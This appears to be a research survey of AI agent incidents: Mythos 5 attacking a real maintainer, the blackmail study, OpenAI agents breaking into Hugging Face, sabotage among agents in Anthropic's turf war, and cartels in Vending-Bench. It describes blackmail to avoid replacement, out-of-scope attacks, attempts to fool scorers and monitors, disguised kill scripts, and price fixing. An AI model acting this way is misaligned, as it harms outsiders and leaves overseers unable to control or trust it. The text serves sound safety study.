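Their method relies on how long-running agents handle memory. When the record of its work gets too long, the agent condenses it into a summary and continues from that. In the incident, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and surroundings, so the agent could later treat an early guess as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the agent carry on in some replays, and in others stopped and asked the model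 whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, the agent continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Those three are alarming, but the other 22 matter too. Sixteen facts about the maintainer had no visible effect on the agent's behaviour, while one plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks. This supports AISI's view that the lack of such an instruction contributed to the incident. However, the replays began after the agent had committed to the plan, so they show how readily it stops but can't be used to estimate how often it would start such an attack.

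The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued the bad arguments in its answers. The most common, found in 90% of the answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the target was planted, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was circular and used a sound moral rule to excuse breaking it. Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

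All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the agent proceed. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Incompetence is a poor explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

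Anthropic found a similar bias when it examined four other incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. In July the company had said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Its reasoning also led an automated monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An operator who relies on software to monitor an agent's reasoning could therefore miss such an attack.

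So far, the accounts of the AISI incident come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model. In August, AISI said it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. That review had not appeared by 23 October, when Järviniemi and colleagues reported that AISI was still sharing the transcripts with METR. A separate agreement between Anthropic and METR covers Anthropic's own four incidents.

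### The blackmail experiments of 2025

A year before the incident, researchers had observed AI agents pressuring a person in a closed simulation. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues for Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at invented companies. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from emails that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Nobody suggested blackmail. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair to stop the replacement.

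Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The scenario gave the model two possible motives for blackmail, a conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, and the researchers tested them separately. When the replacement had the same goal as the model, models still resorted to blackmail, though at widely varying rates. To test a conflict of goals alone, the researchers used another scenario, in which the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company. Models leaked the documents even when they faced no threat of replacement. With both motives removed, the leaks stopped, but some blackmail remained, most notably from Gemini 2.5 Pro. So most of the models used the secret they had found only when the executive stood in the way of something they were pursuing.

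The usual objection is that the researchers left the models little else to do. They wrote a story that packed a deadline, a villain and a compromising secret into a handful of emails. They acknowledge that it forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers more options. A model might also recognise the plot and continue it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test, though a model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence, as Anthropic later learned with Mythos 5.

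The objection applies only partly to AISI's incident. Nobody planted the maintainer or wrote a secret for the agent to find, and the agent could have reported that it was stuck. It also faced no threat of replacement, so a wish to avoid being shut down can't explain what it did. But an agent that has run out of permitted routes, or believes it has, is still in a constrained situation, and most everyday tasks are probably less confining. To that extent, the objection holds for both cases.

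### What newer models do

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out whether the July behaviour was limited to one run. Each challenge had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far each of eight models went towards attacking an outsider, from looking up the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. They also classified the reasons the models gave for holding back.

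| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
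| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might try where the attack is easier. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 54 of 200 runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 11. It ran out of room for its own text in 153 of the 200 runs, so longer runs could have produced more of this behavior.

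The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a similar gap in Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident. When the replays started from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

But the newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested, so AISI's researchers can't tell how far these models have become safer and how far they have become better at spotting a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs.

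A model tends to hold back when it suspects that its conduct is being judged, but it may attack people more readily when it suspects only that they and its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

The result also depends heavily on the test. In a replication that Anthropic based on one of its own incidents, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests count different acts, which may account for some of the difference. But the higher rates came from a task with no permitted solution,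 the same condition that AISI created by accident in July.

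## Break-ins in which agents followed one another

A single agent carried out most of the campaign against the open-source maintainer. About two weeks earlier, some 700 of OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many joined after other agents posted instructions. Their messages and reasoning show how hostile behavior can spread when agents can read what others are doing.

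*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

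This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are therefore rough.

### How the attack spread

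The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, and some had the budget to run for days. Many had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

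The main message board began when an agent got stuck. Late on 8 July, the agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that the flaw it was working on couldn't reveal the flag because the program discarded the output. It had noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store and that it could create folders there. It created a folder whose name was a request for ideas, so that any agent listing the store's contents would see it.

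Other stuck agents were searching the same store for a way around their own tasks. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took only four hours to develop a cheat that let them work out any task's flag without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI was running no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

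On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent discovered how to get private files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent used the same method and posted its version. A third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

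The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, one agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a few coordinators were assigning the others to separate "lanes". OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents often recognised that the break-ins were outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others joined with hardly any deliberation. Each agent that joined could add a credential, a tool or a set of instructions, which made it easier for the next one to join.

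Agents also pressured one another to join risky experiments on the scoring system. Some looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to give up their own chance of passing. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours, another urged it to keep its commitment because the result would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, the first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and decided to go ahead. This shows that agents on the board could persuade each other to act against their own assigned interests, although the experiment wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face.

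The figure of over 90% covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. Most of the 533 had reached the board while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, and the 700 attackers were among them.

The attackers shared one operator but acted more like 700 separate parties than one. OpenAI hadn't told any of them to attack Hugging Face, and at least one agent looked at the malicious datasets, decided an attacker had made them and didn't join in.

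The attack ended partly by luck. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

### What the agents were looking for

The accounts differ on why the agents wanted access to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for solutions. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, takes a similar view. His *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm that stayed focused on getting the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

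The agents could already produce the flags, so a stolen list of answers was of little use to them, but they believed they still needed a way to make their answers look honestly earned. To check this, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per attacker.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
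| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis assigned each attacker one main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These reasons are hard to separate because an agent might read another's record to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. Many agents broke in without a clear idea of what they would find, looking for anything useful.

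METR's reading is better supported, although the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. Anderson published his article the day their report came out, relying on what was public by then, including a talk OpenAI had given at a security conference. He noted that outside investigations were still under way. In both accounts, the agents went to Hugging Face to get something, and neither account found that they had a grudge against the company.

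### Copying or reacting alike

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. When hundreds of copies of one model face the same problem, many may do the same thing without influencing each other.

Several findings point to such a shared reaction. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so the agents that gathered there had a similar problem before they met. Other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. On 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent that couldn't find a file during a training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it.

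The evidence of copying is equally clear. On 9 July, one agent created a folder as a personal mailbox so that replies to it wouldn't get lost among thousands of others. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea and called its folder an inbox. It had apparently not seen the first folder, and the different name is consistent with independent invention. Later, a third agent inspected another agent's inbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made its own, copying both the idea and the style of name.

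By that standard, the method used against Hugging Face clearly spread by copying. Hundreds of agents used the same flaw in its servers on the same morning without each discovering it independently. The timing also fits, because many of them had been stuck for a day or more, and participation jumped once an agent had confirmed that the method worked.

It's much less clear that the willingness to attack spread in the same way. The post gave the agents a working method as well as an example, and agents that were already willing may have lacked only the method. The phrase "peers doing it" comes from one agent, and Wijk and colleagues don't say how many others reasoned like that. In their sample, 21 of the 100 attackers mentioned helping other agents, but that isn't the same as treating other agents' behaviour as permission. Stated reasons may also understate the influence of peers, since people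 who follow a crowd often give some other reason, and a model's written reasoning may be no more complete.

One exchange suggests that agents could change each other's minds about what was acceptable, and so restrain one another as well as follow one another into attacks. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It suspected that this would be social engineering, so it asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had found both the stolen credentials and the flaw in Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it. A single veto doesn't show how often agents restrained one another.

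An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same impossible task under different conditions:

- The agent finds exposed credentials but no messages. This would show how often it attacks by itself.
- It finds instructions for the attack, with no sign that anyone has used them. A rise would show the effect of having a method.
- It finds messages from many agents that are attacking, but no instructions. A rise here would show the effect of example.
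- It finds instructions together with objections from other agents, which would test whether restraint spreads as well.

Running a model from a different developer through the same conditions would show how much depends on the agents being near-identical. Outsiders can't do any of this with the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The published figures don't include how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so that share doesn't show that Sol was less likely to join.

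Training complicates the distinction further. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It found that some had learned in training to improvise their own channels when that tool was missing, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A readiness to follow other agents may therefore be a trait all the copies shared, in which case they copied each other because they were alike.

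### The argument about correlated failures

The agents in ExploitGym misbehaved in a particular situation. They didn't need to be secretly pursuing the same bad goal everywhere, as the model does in many theories of dangerous AI. Anderson argues that misbehavior like theirs can be just as serious when many copies of a model are running, because if one copy goes wrong in a given situation, the others are likely to do the same.

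He describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a bad idea passes from agent to agent, as it may have done on the message board. In the second, many agents share an environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, and something in it triggers bad behaviour in all of them, even if they have no contact with each other. OpenAI's report contains an example close to the second. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

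If copies of a model fail together, one copy cannot reliably monitor another, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. The investigators' trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this recommendation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

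He calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mostly have given them an excuse for what they were inclined to do. It was also unclear when he wrote how much alignment training the models had received. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of bad ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to reduce, but he adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

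Anderson also claims that groups of rogue agents will tend to have bigger goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. He admits that the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed. The agents did seek each other out because they were stuck, but their goal remained a passing score even as their methods became more severe, going from asking for ideas to breaking into a company in about three days.

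It is also uncertain how much working as a group helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent probably couldn't have, partly because some members were willing to fail their own tasks to learn something for the others. But the group never found a general way past the imagined scorer, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same amount of computing. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, because a group can do more before the defenders respond.

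### Hostility and disregard for a boundary

A break-in is an adversarial act whatever the agent's motive, and Hugging Face had to deal with the damage. But the motive affects what the agent does next. A hostile agent might strike back when its target resists, while an agent that is only trying to obtain something may look elsewhere or give up.

The evidence from Hugging Face suggests disregard for the company rather than hostility toward it. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while working out what it could do. One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete the company's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials. After Hugging Face cut off access, one remaining agent guessed that the service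 was overloaded and decided to wait, while another posted to the board that its credential no longer worked. The investigators describe no attempt to punish the company.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them went on to do it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, or that they had no way to report it.

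Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their own test agents. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's incidents included agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Such cheating again suggests disregard. Anthropic has withdrawn its claim that the models in its four break-ins mistook their targets for simulations, so it is unclear whether the models knew they were crossing a boundary. The withdrawal doesn't suggest that they wanted to hurt anyone.

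All of these were test agents, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is a good reason not to apply the rates from July to agents in ordinary use.

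However, an AI personal assistant in Australia found a security hole while booking a fitness class. It was a deployed agent on an everyday errand, so a hacking test with impossible tasks can't explain why it found the hole. It also had no quarrel with the fitness business. An agent in that position could report the hole, ignore it or use it to get the booking. Only using it would be an adversarial act, and even then the agent would be disregarding a boundary to get a place in a class.

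Anderson's second route matters here because popular assistants run on a small number of models. If one copy of a model finds a security flaw in a booking site and uses it as a convenient way in, other copies that visit the site for other customers may do the same. This would look like a coordinated attack to the business, even though the agents had not exchanged any messages.

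## Agents given conflicting orders: retaliation and truce

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had similar problems and gained by helping one another, but when agents have incompatible orders, each can finish its task only if the others fail. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the company deliberately created such a conflict.

Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told all three to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a service that users don't see, which was on a fourth machine the copies shared. Each copy had to use a different programming language from the other two, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model.

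Anthropic calls the result a "turf war". Every model in the test soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work and began sabotaging the others while protecting its own program.

### How an accident became a fight

Psychologists use the term "hostile attribution" for assuming that someone's interference is deliberate when it may be accidental. The set-up made that mistake easy. Suppose one agent installs its Rust version of the backend and moves on to testing. Ten minutes later, a second agent, which has orders to use TypeScript and no information about the first, installs its own version over the top. When the Rust agent next checks, it finds its program stopped and an unfamiliar one running, just as it would after a deliberate attack.

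If the Rust agent then writes a script that shuts down the TypeScript version whenever it appears, the TypeScript agent will find that somebody is now blocking it, as it suspected. The conflict still began with two agents following their orders.

The sabotage grew more severe as the runs went on. Agents disabled one another's user accounts and left programs running that looked for and killed rival processes. Some of the code was self-replicating malware. A program that repeatedly kills a rival process also makes hostile acts more frequent, because a single decision leads to a new attack each time the process restarts. The number of parties couldn't grow because the researchers had fixed it at three.

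Agents also hid what they were doing. One running on Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a harmless-sounding name that changed with every installation. Others planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. In a three-way fight, such a disguise can lead to retaliation against an agent that did nothing, and it makes the original misunderstanding harder to clear up.

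An agent running on Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, considered cutting off the other two agents' access to the machine. It noted that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live version of a service). An agent could therefore see the most drastic step available as a way to restore order.

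It is uncertain how much of the sabotage came from agents believing the others were hostile. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 pressured an open-source maintainer without any sign of a grievance, so an agent might remove a rival's program simply because it is in the way. But Anthropic reports that in the runs that ended well, agents stopped escalating after they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile, which fits the idea that this mistaken belief kept the fight going. Researchers could test this directly by telling some agents at the start that two colleagues have different orders for the same backend. If those agents sabotaged each other just as much as agents who weren't told, the conflicting goals would be enough to explain the sabotage.

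### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. In the remaining runs, the agents never resolved the conflict.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
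| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by a lockout that gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, in some of them after a lockout |

According to Hyrax, a software blog, 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6, the two oldest models, ended by force. This is consistent with the description from Anthropic, which blames the models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

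Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs. However, according to Anthropic, the Mythos models often succeeded in locking out their rivals before they resolved the conflict productively. Such a run counts as a truce because the agent later reversed the lockout, but locking out a rival is still a concern even when it is temporary. Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 118 runs included a lockout.

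In the truces, agents apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program). Removing the malicious code is better evidence of a change of course than an apology alone. MJ Rathbun, for example, had apologised to Shambaugh but left its attack online.

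In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents chose a language by writing a version of the program in each one, measuring which performed best and agreeing to keep it. In one run, the agent that proposed this had orders to use Rust, and its reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their languages gracefully.

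The agents had stopped fighting, but two of the three had abandoned their instructions under an arrangement that no person had approved. If the three operators worked for the same company, they might have been happy with the fastest program. They might also have had reasons for choosing Go or TypeScript that a speed test would not measure, such as a team that knew the language. In a truce where the agents stop and ask, the people who gave the orders still make that decision.

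Mythos 5 also ran most of the campaign against the open-source maintainer, so its truces with copies of itself are weak evidence of how it treats people. Copies of one model may agree easily because they reason alike and tend to propose the same terms. Agents from three different developers, or two agents and an annoyed engineer, would be a harder test.

The experiment also can't show how often such fights happen. The researchers assigned the contradictory tasks, didn't tell the agents about each other and gave them enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real use inspired the set-up, but it doesn't describe the case. A company could prevent much of the damage by restricting each agent's access and telling it who else is working on the system.

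Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by each agent ensures good coordination. People have norms, reputations and courts to keep their disputes in check, while an agent starts with no reputation to lose and no colleague who will remember what it did. The lockouts support Anthropic's conclusion, since the more capable models were quicker to use force effectively. But the newer models also settled far more of their disputes than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did, so greater ability may have helped agents both to attack and to reconcile afterwards.

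### When a quarrel grows

Retaliation keeps a dispute alive only if there is enough of it. In a simple model where the reply ratio, r, never changes, one hostile act provokes r others, those provoke r² more, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total, including the first act, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5, an insult leads to 2 hostile acts in all. At r = 0.9 it leads to 10, and at r = 0.95 to 20. Raising r by 0.05 therefore adds only about a fifth of an act in a calm setting (r = 0.5), but ten acts at r = 0.9. Above r = 1, the total has no limit. At r = 1.2, the tenth round of replies contains about 6 hostile acts on average and the twentieth about 38, although a quarrel may still end early if nobody answers the first insult.

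Speed is the most obvious of several ways agents could raise r, but its effect is indirect because r counts replies, not minutes. A chain of ten messages takes nine days if each reply takes a day, and four and a half hours if each comes at OpenClaw's default wake-up interval of 30 minutes. Speed raises r only if it changes whether people answer, for example because they are still angry when the next message arrives or because a moderator has had no time to intervene.

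The ease of replying has a more direct effect. People ignore most provocations because a good retort takes time, but an agent can answer all of them. Suppose two people each answer half of the hostile messages they get. One insult then produces an average of 2 messages, counting the insult itself. If an agent that always answers replaces one of them, an insult from the agent produces an average of 3. The increase is modest because the person still ignores half of the agent's messages. If such agents replace both people, the exchange continues until something outside it stops it. An agent can also easily send several messages where a person would send one, which multiplies r.

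An agent's persistence can prolong a quarrel that people would tire of. If, for example, a person has a 90% chance of replying to an insult, and that chance halves with each further round, the exchange averages about 2.4 hostile acts, including the insult. If the chance stays at 90% because an agent rereads the grievance in its notes every morning, the average is 10.

All these values are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The model treats a rude comment and a leaked address as the same kind of act, and it leaves out bystanders who join in later. It also counts a quarrel as over when one side is locked out and can no longer reply, so a low reply ratio doesn't necessarily mean peace.

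By the same arithmetic, an agent could also calm a conflict. It has no pride to defend, and its operator can tell it to ignore insults, which is roughly the opposite of MJ Rathbun's instructions. If the agent complies, its reply ratio is zero, and a hostile message to it leads to nothing further.

### Forgiving a mistake

An agent that never retaliates, however, invites others to take advantage of it. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

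In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Over repeated rounds, defecting can score less overall because the other player can punish it later. A famous strategy called tit-for-tat does this simply, by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

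Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, provided neither makes a mistake. Here is what happens when player A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident:

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

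The feud continues until another mistake interrupts it. Each player is only copying the other, but both average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to make both players defect at the same time. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, the pair spends about a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each player averages 2.25 points a round. Wikipedia's editing bots have undone one another's changes in a similarly mechanical way.

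Tit-for-tat has a reply ratio, r, of exactly 1, because every defection provokes one more. Forgiving some defections brings r below 1. If both players forgive one defection in three, r is 2/3, and a mistake leads on average to 3 defections, including the mistake itself, before both players go back to cooperating.

The classic rule for these payoffs is to forgive a defection one time in three, the highest rate at which others can't gain by exploiting the forgiveness. A player who defects once against a forgiving player gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the defector goes back to cooperating and gets 0 instead of 3 if the victim retaliates. If the victim forgives with probability f, the expected punishment is 3 × (1 − f) points, which is at least as large as the gain of 2 only if f is no more than 1/3.

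A player who defects in every round is easier to deter. Against an opponent who forgives with probability f, this player gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4f. That exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation only if f is above 1/2. The tighter limit on f therefore comes from the occasional cheat, who hopes a single defection will pass for a mistake.

The first overwrite in Anthropic's turf war was much like player A's mistake. A forgiving agent would have let it pass, or asked who else was using the machine, before writing a kill script. But in the prisoner's dilemma both players do well once they cooperate, whereas only one language could end up running on the shared server. Forgiveness could end the sabotage, but somebody still had to choose the language.

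### How language models play

Early experiments suggest that some models are much more forgiving than others. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 play against a program that defected once and then cooperated in every remaining round. GPT-4 never cooperated again, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated once and then returned to cooperation.

GPT-4 may have been exploiting the other player rather than holding a grudge, since its moves would have looked the same either way. The paper notes that defecting can be the best choice even in a repeated game, especially when the other player is sure to cooperate, and so won't retaliate, or when the number of rounds is known in advance.

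*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found the opposite tendency in Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. The researchers tested the models against players that chose at random, with varying chances of cooperating, and all three cooperated more than people do in comparable games. The two papers' differing results are a reason not to generalize about how language models behave in a conflict. All four models tested are also long out of date.

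Anthropic had recent models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply cut the points they earned. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, which it presents as an example of conformity, along with a writing workshop in which several agents gave their first story the same title. Identical agents make the same mistake about when to defect at the same time, so no agent is left whose continued cooperation might prevent conflict.

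### Threats and cartels in a vending-machine market

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco AI testing company Andon Labs, gives models more choices than the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to a description quoted by Futurism. The competitors can send each other email, goods and money, according to TechFeed. They know their rivals are AI agents but not which models they are, because they all use human pseudonyms.

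Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic found a likely cause of Opus 4.7's misconduct. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents, and that this training inadvertently contributed to bad conduct, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left it out for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the lies, threats, cartels and unpaid refunds then disappeared.

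Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke a price agreement. In one message it warned that it and an ally had deeper reserves and that a third seller "would bleed out first".

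The change in training probably mattered, since Anthropic investigated the cause and the worst conduct stopped after the company acted. But Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. A firm test would compare two models that differ only in whether they received the business training.

The improvement in behavior came with lower earnings. In the single-player game, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Better behavior does not explain the whole drop, since Opus 4.8 made $5,787 at a lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its records too often.

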